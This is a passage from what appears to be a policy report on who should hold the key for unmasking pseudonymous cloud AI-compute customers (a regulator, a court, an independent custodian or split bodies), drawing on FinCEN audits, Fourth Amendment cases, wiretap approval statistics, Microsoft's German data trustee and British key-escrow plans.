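Export officials looking for a sanctioned company among cloud customers would also start with a name. An agency with the key could find the company by opening every record, but that would defeat the purpose of sealing them. If the scheme derived codes from company names with a secret formula, the agency could instead work out the company's code and look for it in the reports, which would be an advantage over asking every provider. Working out the code would also reveal which code belongs to the company, so it should need the same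 approvals and log entry as any other unmasking.

The names' contribution to the results is harder to judge. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies largely do not collect data on their use of bank reports or the effect on cases, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022). GAO also found that law enforcement accessed only about 5.4 per cent of the cash reports filed in FinCEN's portal from 2014 to 2023, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). Cash reports resemble cloud usage reports more than suspicious activity reports do, because banks file them on everyone above a threshold, suspicious or not. If officials never look at most cash reports, sealing the names would probably not hinder investigators much.

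#### What the auditors found

The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) reports that in 2019 about 14,000 people outside FinCEN could search the database directly. About 35,000 more had access through 11 agencies to which FinCEN had given full copies of the data. FinCEN had not documented why it began giving out copies or how it reviewed each agency's request. One of the 11, a banking regulator, had a copy for more than ten years without a written agreement, until FinCEN ended its access in 2022. FinCEN's own lists showed 13 agencies with copies in one place and 14 in another.

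These are failures of record-keeping, and the audit does not show that anyone misused a name. FinCEN accepted all 14 recommendations and has renewed more than 70 per cent of its agreements. But the failures count against agency custody, which depends on the agency knowing who has access to what. If a cloud regulator shared a file of unmasked customers' names with other agencies, guarding the key well would soon no longer protect those customers.

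The audit also counts in the agency's favour, because the public knows about these failures only because an inspector had the right to look. But the inspection was slow. Fieldwork began in June 2019, and the report came out in February 2026 with user numbers more than six years old.

### When the approver works for the requester's boss

The main objection to letting the regulator hold the key is that the agency that wants a customer's name would also decide whether to release it. The intelligence system avoids part of this problem. An FBI agent who wants a name from an NSA report has to persuade the NSA, which has its own director and its own reasons for caution, such as protecting its sources. In a cloud regulator, the analyst and the approver would have the same director, who might want results from both. Intelligence unmasking is therefore better evidence for splitting these roles between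 two agencies than for giving both to one.

A separate unmasking office could restore some of that distance if it had its own head, budget and lawyers and got no credit for successful investigations. Its staff should also work well away from the investigators. The NSA employees who worked alongside the briefers were supposed to pass on requests to their own agency, but some ended up writing the justifications. Even then, a director acting on political orders could replace the office's head.

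Two-person approval protects well against one dishonest or curious employee, who would need to recruit or deceive a colleague. It protects less well against a shared habit of approving requests, especially among people who sign dozens a day. At five requests a year, fatigue should not be a problem. However, the system has to enforce the second approval. GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026), an audit of FinCEN's register of company owners, found that some staff got access on forms that a senior official had not signed, although FinCEN said the official had approved them. The device that holds the key could be set to work only after both officers had approved with their own credentials.

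Written reasons did little to slow the briefers' requests, since everyone involved understood the boilerplate. Such reasons are more useful when someone reviews the requests later. Bash could reconstruct the requests that officials had made to the NSA four years earlier because the NSA had kept a record of each one. The FBI had mixed its unmasking requests with other requests for information, so someone had to sort through them. A cloud regulator's form should ask for facts that a reviewer can check later, such as the usage figures that prompted the request and what the analyst learned without the customer's name.

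Access also needs an end date. FinCEN's policy required it to reconsider each agency's need for a full copy at least every five years, and the auditors found no evidence that it had. Treasury OIG's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2024), an earlier report in the same series, found that FinCEN's own staff also kept accounts for too long. FinCEN has done better with the newer register of company owners, where software deletes inactive users and staff review everyone's use monthly. The FBI's agreement to use that register expired in February 2026, and nobody renewed it.

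The register has kept its information even after some access to it ended. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted about 99 per cent of companies from reporting their owners. A year later the database still held about 16.4 million reports, all searchable, and FinCEN planned to finish the rule before deciding what to do with the reports it no longer required. A cloud statute should set the deletion date in advance, so that the agency destroys each sealed record along with the last usage report it belongs to. It should also require the provider to give the customer a new code once an inquiry closes.

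## The case for requiring a court

The main reason to involve a court is that a judge does not work for the agency that wants a customer's name. The judge could authorise each unmasking while another body holds the key, or the court could also hold the key and open the records itself.

### Signing the order or holding the key

Authorisation alone works much like an ordinary search warrant. The agency files its facts, and a judge checks them against the grounds in the statute, then grants or refuses the request with written reasons. The judge gets no credit if the investigation succeeds. After a few years of written decisions, the agency and the customers would know whether a tenfold jump in usage is enough to justify unmasking. A higher court can correct a judge's legal mistakes, but an appeal does little good once the agency knows the customer's name, so the statute would have to allow one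 before the custodian opens the record.

If the court held the key as well as issuing the orders, the agency could not unmask a customer without an order. When the agency holds the key, its director can ignore the court, which can only punish someone afterwards. Federal judges have life tenure, so a president can't dismiss one for refusing. Courts also have experience with secrets. US wiretap law, for instance, makes judges responsible for sealing the recordings and deciding who keeps them.

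Even so, the case for a court as custodian is the weaker of the two. Judges and clerks do not run cryptographic hardware, and hackers have broken into the US courts' filing systems. The federal courts have no inspector general, so if a clerk misused the key, the courts would be investigating themselves. No court is known to hold such a key for a regulator. A simpler fix is to program the device that holds the key to open a record only when it receives an order with the court's digital signature. The court would have to protect its signing key, but a thief who stole it would still need the device and the records.

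### What a subpoena already gets

US law does not require the government to get a judge's approval before obtaining a cloud customer's name. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers companies that sell computer storage or processing to the public over a network, which seems to include renting out AI chips. The Act's relevant section in the U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, sets different requirements for different kinds of customer information. For basic details such as a name, the government needs only a subpoena, a written demand that prosecutors can issue through a grand jury and that an agency can issue itself if a statute authorizes it.

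| Information about C-117 | Least the government needs |
|---|---|
| Legal name and address | Subpoena |
| Telephone number, account number, assigned network address | Subpoena |
| Credit card or bank account that pays the bills | Subpoena |
| Start date, types of service, times and lengths of sessions | Subpoena |
| Beneficial owners | Probably a court order |
| Technical details of each job | Probably a court order |
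| Stored files | A warrant, in practice |

The two "probably" entries are inferences, because the Act lists what the government can get with a subpoena and requires a court order or warrant for everything else about a customer. An email address may count as a "subscriber number or identity", which is on the list, but a chart of the company's owners probably doesn't. To get a court order, the government must offer "specific and articulable facts" showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. A warrant requires probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. An export official who is only checking a licence isn't conducting a criminal investigation, so they could use the Act to get Larkspur's name but probably not its owners.

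The Commerce Department can already subpoena records under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A provider can refuse to comply with an agency's subpoena, and the agency must then ask a court to enforce it, so a judge normally gets involved only when the provider resists. The FBI can also demand records through national security letters, which don't need a judge's approval either. In 2025 it used them to make 7,680 requests for subscriber information alone, concerning 1,690 people, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's annual report to Congress (2026). The government doesn't have to tell the customer about any of these demands.

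Requiring a court order for unmasking would therefore protect customers more than current law does, but it would be easy to evade. An official who failed to persuade a judge to open the sealed record could subpoena the provider for C-117's name. To prevent this, Congress would have to make the court the only way to get the name behind a code, and forbid the agency to ask the FBI to get the name for it. Otherwise, it would hardly matter which court approves unmaskings or how strict its test is.

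### What *Carpenter* changed

Congress could also leave the court out, unless the Constitution requires one. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search someone's private papers. The Supreme Court has made a large exception, called the third-party doctrine. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), it held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips he had given his bank. The Court reasoned that by sharing the information, he had accepted the risk that the bank would pass it to the government. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the telephone numbers a subscriber dials.

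*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the doctrine. Police had obtained at least seven days of a robbery suspect's mobile phone location records from his carriers without a warrant, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was a search. It treated these records differently from bank records because they reveal far more about a person's life and because nobody really chooses to share them, since carrying a phone is close to unavoidable. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended the ruling to two hours of location data that Google had stored for its users.

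Neither decision overruled *Miller* or *Smith*, and a cloud customer's name looks much more like a bank record than like a trail of movements. Larkspur gave its name to the provider to sign a contract. Two years of monthly usage reports are more revealing, since they show the course of a company's research and let officials look back at it whenever they like. But they don't show anyone visiting a doctor, and the Supreme Court has long given companies weaker privacy rights than individuals. Many of the customers that interest export officials are foreign and may have no Fourth Amendment rights. Whether unmasking should require a court is therefore probably for Congress to decide. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Chatrie*, would drop the third-party doctrine and ask whether the records are the customer's own "papers". That test might protect Larkspur's stored files, but it is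 unlikely to protect the provider's customer list.

*Chatrie* is more useful for its facts, because the police got coded data first and names later. After a bank robbery in Virginia in 2019, a magistrate issued one warrant for a three-step process. Google first gave the police location data, without names, for 19 users who were near the bank. The police picked nine and got more data on their movements, still without names, then picked three and got their identities. The warrant gave officers almost no guidance on how to choose. They first asked for further data and account information on all 19, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted, as Justice Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that Justice Sotomayor joined.

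Jackson would have held the last two steps unconstitutional because officers could get more data, and finally names, without showing a magistrate why they needed those particular users' information. The majority left that question to the appeals court. However that court rules, a cloud statute should avoid the same design. A judge who approves a year's programme of coded reports hasn't considered whether to unmask C-117, so the agency should have to return to court for each customer it wants to identify.

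A court requirement does not keep the number of requests low either. Google received 982 of these warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. It has since moved the location data onto users' devices and told the Court that it can no longer answer such warrants. A cloud provider couldn't do the same with its customers' names.

### A test from libel cases

A court needs a standard for deciding when the agency's reasons outweigh a customer's anonymity. American judges have already developed standards for internet libel suits, in which someone wants to sue a critic who wrote under a pseudonym.

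Dendrite International, a New Jersey software company, sued several people over posts on a Yahoo message board and asked a court to let it find out who they were. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a state appeals court set out what a plaintiff has to do first:

1. try to notify the anonymous writer, and allow time to oppose the request;
2. identify the exact statements at issue;
3. produce enough evidence to support each element of the claim.

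The judge then weighs the writer's right to speak anonymously against the strength of the case and the need to reveal the name. The court refused to unmask one of the writers because Dendrite had not shown that his posts harmed the company.

In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a Delaware town councillor wanted the name of an anonymous online critic. The state's Supreme Court kept the notice and evidence requirements but dropped the separate weighing, which it thought added nothing. A plaintiff needs enough evidence to get past summary judgment, the stage at which a judge throws out claims too weak for trial. The court excused plaintiffs from proving things they can't know without the name, such as whether the writer knew a statement was false. The councillor also lost, because the court thought no reasonable reader would take the posts as statements of fact.

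*Cahill* is more predictable, but *Dendrite* suits cloud customers better because some have far more to lose than others from being identified. Only *Dendrite* lets a judge refuse a well-supported request when revealing the customer's name would do more harm than good.

Suppose the statute allows unmasking when an account appears to have been hijacked, and C-117 has gone from 4,000 chips to 40,000 in a month. The provider can pass a notice to the customer without telling the agency who the customer is, preferably by telephone in case the hijacker reads the customer's email. The agency can easily point to the reports that worry it, but its evidence is thin because a company starting a larger model would produce the same jump. The agency might add a statement from the provider that someone ordered the extra chips from an unfamiliar login. Even then, the request would probably fail the final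 weighing, because the provider can warn Larkspur and freeze the new chips without the agency knowing the name.

The result changes if the agency suspects that C-117 is a front for a sanctioned company. Notifying the customer would then warn a suspect, so the judge should instead appoint a lawyer with a security clearance to argue the customer's side without contacting it. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists in secret, can appoint outside lawyers in a similar role. The agency can't prove who owns C-117 before it has the name, and under *Cahill* it wouldn't have to. It should still have to show some connection, such as an intelligence report that the sanctioned company began renting about 4,000 chips in the same week as C-117. A judge would probably grant this request, because the agency needs the name itself, and asking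 the provider to investigate won't help if the agency doubts the provider's identity check.

Courts would not have to apply either test to cloud customers, because both tests protect anonymous speech and renting chips is mostly not speech. To require one, Congress would have to write it into the statute.

### How often judges refuse

Critics of court approval say that judges sign whatever the government puts in front of them. The figures for wiretaps seem to bear them out. EPIC's *Title III Wiretap Orders*, a table from a privacy group that draws on official reports, lists 70,069 authorised wiretaps and 42 refusals from 1968 to 2018, or about one refusal in 1,700 applications. The California Department of Justice's *Electronic Interceptions Report* for 2025 counts 317 applications, all of which the state's courts approved, 11 of them with changes. For foreign-intelligence surveillance, the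 U.S. Department of Justice gives two sets of figures for the same court in the same year:

| | Applications | Refused in full | Refused in part | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California wiretaps, 2025 | 317 | 0 | – | 11 |
| Foreign-intelligence surveillance, 2025, final applications | 250 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Foreign-intelligence surveillance, 2025, proposed applications | 257 | 3 | 15 | 82 |

The intelligence court changed about 3 per cent of what it received by the first count, and changed or refused 39 per cent by the second, which also includes a few requests purely for physical searches. The counts differ because the government must send the court a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision. The court's questions lead the government to rewrite some applications and withdraw others, and the first count leaves out most of these revisions and withdrawals. Ordinary wiretap statistics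 don't record such drafts, so, like the intelligence agencies' unmasking totals, they don't show whether review was careful.

Judges may also see few bad requests. California's Department of Justice attributes its lack of refusals to prosecutors applying only after they decide that a wiretap is necessary and legally justified. This explanation is convenient but plausible, because wiretaps cost $92,963 on average in 2025, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, which gives prosecutors reason to drop weak applications early. Intelligence agencies refused 1.8 per cent of the unmasking requests they decided that year, which makes them appear stricter than wiretap judges. But an official can request an unmasking by filling in a web form, so more of those requests probably deserve refusal.

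Even the number of applications judges modify may reflect local habits more than scrutiny. In California, judges in Ventura County modified all six applications they received, while judges in Los Angeles and Riverside counties modified none of the 248 they received.

The most troubling evidence is how quickly judges review warrants. In *Unwarranted Warrants?*, de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) studied search warrant reviews in Utah. They found that judges eventually approved 98 per cent of warrants, and more than 93 per cent on first submission. The median review took three minutes, and judges approved one warrant in ten within a minute of opening it. After allowing for the warrants' length and complexity, the researchers concluded that judges probably had not read many of them carefully or in full. The Utah Judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the article contained inaccuracies and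 that its methods had problems. Three minutes may be enough for a short, routine warrant, but one minute seems too short for all but a few.

With only five requests a year under a cloud scheme, a judge might see one in a career and not know what a normal training run looks like. Congress could assign the requests to a few named judges, give them a technical adviser who doesn't work for the agency, and have a lawyer oppose every request. The opposing lawyer probably matters most, because a judge who hears only from the government has to find the flaws in its case alone.

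The court should publish how many drafts it received and what happened to each. The custodian should separately report every opening, because investigators can report late or not at all. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts had no data from prosecutors on 329 of the 1,735 wiretaps that judges reported authorising in 2025. Some prosecutors may have withheld data to protect continuing investigations.

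### Emergencies

Going to a judge takes time, and foreign hackers who rent cloud servers can abandon them within hours. But the judge can decide quickly. Federal judges can issue warrants by telephone, and the Utah figures show that a court can answer within minutes, whatever they suggest about how carefully it reviews requests. Preparing the evidence and finding a lawyer to oppose the request would take longer, perhaps a day or two.

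Part of that delay does no harm, because the government doesn't need an order to make a provider preserve records. The U.S. Code requires providers to keep existing records for 90 days on request, and for another 90 if the government asks again. An agency could ask the provider to preserve all its records on C-117 without learning who C-117 is. Preserving records would not stop a harmful job or catch someone who was about to disappear, and the request would reveal the agency's interest to the provider.

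US law already lets a provider give customer records to the government without a court order if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay, according to the Act as reprinted by the law firm Combs Waterkotte. The provider may also decline. This exception would be a poor model for unmasking. It leaves the decision to providers, which criminals have fooled with forged requests, and the Act does not require a judge to review the disclosure later. It also wouldn't cover a suspected export violation, or a theft of model weights that put nobody in physical danger.

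Wiretap law has a better procedure. In certain emergencies, a senior official can authorise a wiretap at once, but investigators must apply to a judge within 48 hours. For foreign-intelligence surveillance, the Attorney General has seven days. If the judge refuses, the government generally cannot use what it collected. A cloud statute could likewise let the agency's director approve an emergency unmasking and require the custodian to send the file to a judge the same day, so that the review doesn't depend on the agency requesting it.

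Review after the fact offers less protection against unmasking than against a wiretap, because a judge can order an agency to destroy recordings but can't make an analyst forget the name Larkspur. If the judge disapproves, the agency should have to delete the name, drop any action based on it and tell the customer, and the provider should issue a new code. These consequences need to be automatic, because a court can find a violation and still let the government use what it obtained. In *Chatrie*, the trial judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the officers had reasonably relied on it. Most unmasked customers would never face a criminal trial, so they wouldn't get the chance Chatrie had to object.

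### Orders that cross borders

A US judge can easily order an American provider to name a customer. Unmasking a customer is harder when the provider or the custodian is abroad, or when a foreign government wants a name from the American scheme.

Traditionally, one country's justice ministry sends a treaty request to another's, which reviews it and gets an order from its own courts. A review group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. By then, a monthly code would have changed about ten times and a training run would normally have finished.

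The US CLOUD Act of 2018 created two shortcuts. It confirmed that an American order reaches any data a provider controls, wherever the provider stores it. It also allowed agreements under which each country's investigators can send orders directly to the other's providers in serious criminal cases. The United States has such agreements in force with the United Kingdom and Australia. Foreign orders under these agreements may not target Americans or people in the United States, and a judge or another independent authority must oversee them.

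An American order may conflict with the law where the customer lives. The CLOUD Act gives providers 14 days to ask a court to cancel or change an order on that ground, but only if the order seeks the contents of communications, the customer is a foreigner living abroad, and the other country has an agreement with the United States. A provider ordered to reveal only a name has to rely instead on older, vaguer principles of respect for foreign law.

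The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 18 August 2026. It lets authorities in one member state order data directly from a provider's office or legal representative in another. This covers American companies that offer services in the EU. The provider has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. A judge or public prosecutor may order subscriber data, which includes names, and the police may do so if a judge or prosecutor validates the order. In an emergency, police may sometimes send the order first and get it validated within 48 hours. Orders for the contents of messages need a judge. So European law, like American law, protects names less than contents, and a scheme that required a judge for every unmasking would be stricter than both.

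Under such a scheme, an American agency could also get a name from abroad without going to court. The Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may give to American federal and state authorities, but doesn't stop them from giving a customer's name to a foreign government. A foreign prosecutor could get Larkspur's name from the provider and pass it to the agency. The rule that the agency can get a name only through a court should also cover names it receives from abroad.

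Treaty requests, CLOUD Act agreements and e-Evidence orders mainly serve criminal investigations. They would be of little use to a Dutch regulator that saw a large job stop in Rotterdam on the day C-117 started one in Virginia, and wanted to know whether the two customers were the same company. The two countries could agree to let each other's regulators apply to the court that handles domestic requests, under the same test. The Dutch regulator would then get an answer about one customer without either country having to share its key.

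## The case for an independent custodian

Somebody still has to house and maintain a device that opens a record only on a judge's signed order. That would be an independent custodian's only job. It wouldn't rent out chips, regulate the companies that use them or investigate anyone, so it would gain nothing by revealing a name or hiding one. It could refuse the agency when an order was missing or too broad, or a provider that wanted to know whom the agency had asked about.

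The judge would decide whether C-117's jump in usage justifies unmasking, while the custodian would check only that the order is genuine and still in force, that it covers this record, and that the recipient is the one the judge named. If the regulator stores the sealed records, the custodian needs to hold only the key.

An independent custodian could also answer some questions without naming anyone. If the agency asks whether C-117 and D-042 are the same company, the custodian can open both records and reply yes or no. It can also call Larkspur to warn that its account looks hijacked, without telling the agency who Larkspur is or the provider that the agency is interested. Both uses still require opening a record, so they should need an order and a log entry like any other use.

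Independent custodians differ mainly in who can end the arrangement. The company paying a private trustee can decline to renew its contract, a legislature can repeal the statute a public body works under, and member states can withdraw from the treaty an international body works under.

### Microsoft's German trustee

On 11 November 2015 Microsoft announced it would sell cloud services from two German data centres without controlling access to customers' data. Deutsche Telekom (2015) said T-Systems, its unit for corporate customers, would control access as "data trustee". According to an analyst's note, *Data Trustees May Address Customers' Privacy Concerns* (Cherry, 2015), Microsoft would still build, pay for and operate the data centres. The trustee would also handle governments' legal requests for data.

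According to Microsoft, an engineer who could fix a customer's fault only by looking inside that customer's account had to ask T-Systems for access. The engineer had to give a reason connected with running the service and specify which area to open and for how long. If T-Systems agreed, the engineer could enter only that area while someone from T-Systems watched, and access ended automatically when the time ran out. The log went to a place Microsoft couldn't reach. Visitors to the data centres also needed approval and an escort. An outside company had to approve each new security certificate, so Microsoft couldn't issue one to itself and use it to get in.

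An unmasking should look much like this, with one reason, one record and a log that the requester can't alter. But T-Systems guarded the contents of accounts, not their owners' identities. To send each login to the right place, Microsoft copied an index of customers' internet domains to its data centres around the world, and a domain usually identifies the company. The German cloud is therefore good evidence that a trustee can police access from day to day, but it doesn't show whether a trustee can keep customers' names secret, which nobody had asked T-Systems to do.

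Customers paid more for the service and got fewer features. *Azure Germany in CSP* (2017), a blog post for companies that resell Microsoft's products, said prices were "a little bit higher" than in Microsoft's other European regions. Some services were missing, and resellers needed a separate account. Nextcloud's *Microsoft and Telekom no longer offer cloud storage under German jurisdiction* relays a harsher account from the newspaper Handelsblatt, in which the service cost 25 per cent more than an ordinary cloud and lost Microsoft over €100 million. Companies that wanted secure links to subsidiaries in Asia ran into delays and crashes. Nextcloud sells a competing product, and the 25 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the blog post's "a little bit higher".

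Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for its German cloud in August 2018 and set its closure for 29 October 2021, according to Microsoft's *Welcome to Azure Germany*. Microsoft said that customers' needs had shifted and that the cloud's isolation limited what it could offer them. The replacement data centres also keep customers' data in Germany but connect to Microsoft's global network.

Most of these troubles came from cutting a whole cloud off from the rest of the world. They would not recur with a custodian of names, because opening five small records a year doesn't slow anyone's computing. But the custodian's contract would have the same weakness as the trustee's. Microsoft could end the service when it no longer made commercial sense, even though some customers had presumably chosen it because of the trustee.

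### The trust office for German health data

German law provides a public version. Researchers can apply to use billing data from the public health insurers, which cover more than 70 million people. The data include age, sex, place of residence and diagnoses. Three bodies handle the data so that researchers can follow a patient over the years without learning who it is:

1. Each insurer replaces the patient's insurance number with a temporary code and sends the data to the insurers' national association.
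2. The association gives each record a working number. It sends the medical data with the working numbers to a research data centre, and the temporary codes with the same working numbers to a trust office.
3. The trust office uses a secret key to turn each temporary code into a lasting pseudonym. It sends the pseudonyms and working numbers to the data centre, then deletes its lists.
4. The data centre uses the working numbers to attach the pseudonyms to the medical data.

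The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public health institute, runs the trust office, which never sees a diagnosis or a patient's name. The federal drug regulator runs the data centre, which sees diagnoses but not the insurers' codes. A regulation requires the two to have separate premises, staff, organisation and technology.

This separation protects patients well against a curious researcher or a careless employee, but less well against the government. The Robert Koch Institute belongs to the health ministry's portfolio, as Lübbe and Hampf (2024) state in *Record Linkage im Forschungsverbund und in nationalen Vorhaben*, a talk on how trust offices link medical records. The drug regulator belongs to the same portfolio. A cloud custodian in the same position would be in the Commerce Department's portfolio, alongside the agency that wants the names.

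The procedure is changing in 2026 under a 2024 law. According to Bundesministerium für Gesundheit's *Verordnung zur näheren Regelung von Verfahren nach dem Gesetz zur verbesserten Nutzung* (2024), a draft regulation from the health ministry, the change brings the procedure closer to the European Health Data Space, an EU law on sharing health data. Most of that law's rules on research apply only from March 2029, so until then the trust office's duties depend mainly on German law.

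The trust office makes pseudonyms, but its work for researchers doesn't involve reversing them, so it has no track record of refusing officials who want names. Its closest equivalent in a cloud scheme would be a body that assigns each customer one code across all providers and guards the secret in the formula that makes the codes.

### Britain's licensed key holders

In the 1990s the British government planned to make private companies the custodians of encryption keys. Businesses were starting to encrypt their messages, and the police feared they would no longer be able to read what they lawfully intercepted. The Department of Trade and Industry's consultation paper *Licensing of Trusted Third Parties for the Provision of Encryption Services* (1997) proposed that companies selling encryption services to the public would need a licence as a "trusted third party". They would store copies of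 their customers' decryption keys and surrender them under a warrant from a minister.

To get a licence, a company would have to show that its directors were trustworthy, that it had liability cover and a long-term interest in the business, and that it kept the keys apart from its other work. A government office would deliver each warrant and should receive the key within an hour. The company could obey only genuine warrants and couldn't reveal whom they concerned. It could therefore reject a forged warrant, but not a genuine one in which a minister asked for too much. In a cloud scheme, a judge would have to review whether requests were excessive.

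The plan also gave the police more than they needed, because a customer's key might open messages unrelated to the investigation. For requests from abroad, DTI considered sending the decrypted text instead of the key, but thought this would take too long in urgent cases. A cloud custodian should release only the company's name, never the key, because a name is just as quick to send.

Industry disliked the plan, and in April 1998 a new government made the licences voluntary, though licensed companies that offered encryption would still have to store keys. The Prime Minister then asked a task force of officials and industry experts to reconsider the plan. In six weeks it consulted 23 companies and organisations and five foreign governments. The Cabinet Office's *Encryption and Law Enforcement* (1999) reports that stored keys would have served the police better than any other technique if most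 people had used the system, but the task force did not expect them to. Storage would add costs, customers could buy simpler services abroad, and more sophisticated criminals would avoid anything the government had approved. The task force recommended dropping the requirement to store keys.

DTI's *Promoting Electronic Commerce* (July 1999) confirmed that companies would not have to store keys to join the voluntary scheme. The *Electronic Communications Act 2000* went further and stated that it gave ministers no power to make anyone deposit a key with someone else. No government brought the voluntary scheme into force within the five years Parliament had allowed, so that part of the Act lapsed on 25 May 2005.

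The British plan failed mostly because people could avoid it. A cloud scheme would be harder to avoid because the law would require the provider to seal the customer's name, whether or not the customer agreed. A customer could still rent chips in a country without such a scheme. That is harder than downloading foreign encryption software, but companies do rent chips abroad, which is why the export rule of November 2026 exists.

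### A custodian for several countries

No known international body holds a key like this. Such a body would be most useful if several countries ran schemes and wanted to compare customers. The Dutch regulator could ask it whether the customer behind the vanished Rotterdam job was also C-117, and neither government would have to give the other a name.

International organisations usually have immunity from the courts of the country that hosts them, which would help a custodian resist that government's demands for the key. But if the custodian leaked Larkspur's name, the same immunity could prevent Larkspur from suing, so the treaty would have to create a tribunal to hear customers' claims.

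Governments would probably accept such a body for matching codes long before they let it decide whether to reveal names. The 1997 British paper shows how protective they can be. It proposed that a foreign request for a key should satisfy British law as well as the requesting country's, and that no international tribunal should be able to review a refusal. The United States would likely want at least as much control over the names of its AI companies.

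### Pressure, money and practice

A custodian has to obey the law of the country where it operates, which may include orders to give up the key. Britain created a power to issue such orders after it abandoned the licensing plan. Under a law in force since 2007, the authorities can order someone to disclose a key and forbid them to tell anyone except their lawyers, according to Open Rights Group's *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000/Part III*. Refusal can bring two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency. A private trustee would find it hard to resist such an order and might be forbidden to disclose it.

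A statute can address much of this by making the court's order the only lawful way to use the key, exempting the custodian from every other disclosure power, and requiring it to report any other demand to a legislative committee within days. That would stop an official who was trying to get round the rules, but a government with enough votes could still change them.

T-Systems offered a different kind of protection as trustee, because Microsoft could not get at the data without its help and an American order to Microsoft might therefore have failed. Cherry pointed out in 2015 that no American or European court had tested the idea. Nextcloud thought the arrangement clever but suggested that a foreign government might still force Microsoft to add a back door to the software. An independent custodian would have the same problem if it ran a device that someone else designed and updated, so it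 needs staff who can inspect each update before installing it.

Someone also has to pay the custodian, and whoever does has an interest in its decisions. Deutsche Telekom called its expanded partnership with Microsoft "the next vital step" in growing its own cloud business, so it had a reason to stay on good terms with the company its subsidiary was supposed to police. Money from the regulator's budget would be worse, because the regulator could cut it after the custodian refused a request. A levy on providers, set by the legislature for several years at a time, would avoid both problems. Germany's public insurers pay for the health trust office in a similar way, and they can't stop paying if they dislike what it does.

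The levy could be small. If the custodian has ten staff and costs $2 million a year, each of the 200 customers in the invented scheme would pay $10,000. Larkspur, by comparison, pays about $70 million a year for its 4,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour. However, the custodian's budget also works out to $400,000 for each of the five openings, and a legislature looking for savings might well consider cutting it.

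With so little to do, the staff could also get out of practice. Someone who handles an order every ten weeks may miss a forged signature or not notice for months that the backup device has stopped working. Monthly drills on dummy records, some with deliberately faulty orders, would help with both problems. Giving the custodian related work would help too. The Robert Koch Institute's trust office began with a national register of medical implants and has since taken on other medical data networks, according to the institute's *VIG Trusted Third Party for Implant Register and Health Data* (2022). A cloud custodian could guard keys for other registers, as long as none of them belonged to the AI industry or its regulator.

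An independent custodian is still one body with one key, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Companies told the British task force that a store of keys would attract skilled hackers, though the task force noted that strong security is easier to build in one place than in many. Accidental loss matters less in a cloud scheme than it would have in the British one, because if the device fails and nobody can recover the key, the providers still know their customers and can seal the records again with a new key. Theft can't be repaired this way. Two-person approvals also do little if the custodian's management becomes corrupt, since the managers choose both people. Only dividing the key between separate bodies would deal with that.

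### What the law would have to fix

The statute should require the custodian to refuse an order that lacks the court's signature, has expired, covers more than the named code or comes from the wrong agency, and should allow no other grounds for refusal. If the custodian could also refuse because it disagreed with the judge, it would be acting as a second court without a court's training or appeals. If it spots an apparent mistake, such as a code that doesn't match the usage figures in the order, it may ask the judge once to confirm. Otherwise it must open the record by a deadline. The one-hour limit in the British plan would suit emergencies, and two working days would be enough for other orders.

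*Liability.* The 1997 British paper proposed that customers should have to prove only that their key had been disclosed, not that the company holding it was at fault. The law would cap their compensation. If a tribunal found that the authorities had leaked the key, it would order them to repay the company. The 1999 paper left liability to contracts and existing law. Contracts won't work for a cloud custodian that customers haven't chosen and may never deal with. Copying the 1997 rule would be unfair to the custodian, because Larkspur's name could also leak from its provider, or a journalist could guess it from the size of the job. A fairer rule would make the custodian pay up to a cap unless its logs show that it never opened the record. If it opened the record lawfully and the agency leaked the name, the agency should pay.

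*Term of office.* The head should serve one fixed, non-renewable term of perhaps seven years and be removable only for serious misconduct. For a private trustee, the equivalent is a contract that neither the providers nor the regulator can end early. The British licences would have run for at least five years. Because the regulator keeps reports for 24 months, the trustee's duties should also continue for two years after it stops accepting new records.

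An outside auditor should compare the court's list of orders with the device's log at least once a year. The log should be kept where the people it covers can't reach it, as in Microsoft's German cloud. Here, that means outside the custodian. The auditor also needs to test the device, since a rigged one could unmask a customer without logging it.

A custodian may go bankrupt, lose its licence or lose the public's trust. Microsoft gave its remaining German customers 13 months' notice, and the British plan would have required companies to show in advance how they would protect customers' information if they withdrew. A cloud statute should name a temporary successor before the scheme starts. The successor should generate its own key, because someone may have copied the old one. Providers would then reseal all 200 identity records with the new public key, along with those of former customers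 whose reports the regulator still holds. Once the successor had tested a sample, the old custodian would destroy its key in front of the auditor, and the regulator would delete the records that the old key could open.

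## How a key can be split so that no single body can use it

If unmasking a customer requires several bodies to act together, a thief has to steal from more than one of them, and an official with an order has to compel more than one. This can be arranged by dividing the records that link names to codes, called a record split, or by dividing the key itself, called threshold sharing.

### Dividing the records

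A record split needs no cryptography. When Larkspur opens its account, the provider picks a random file number, say 58. It tells a names office that file 58 belongs to Larkspur, and a codes office that file 58 has the code C-117. To unmask C-117, the codes office looks up the file number and the names office looks up the company. Neither office can do this alone. A judge can follow the arrangement without an expert witness.

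Germany's health data system divides patients' records in a similar way. In *Crypto-Book*, Maheswaran, Jackowitz and colleagues (2014) built a comparable split into a prototype that lets people log in to websites anonymously through a social network account. The social network knows who the user is but not which sites they visit, while each site can tell that a member is visiting but not which one.

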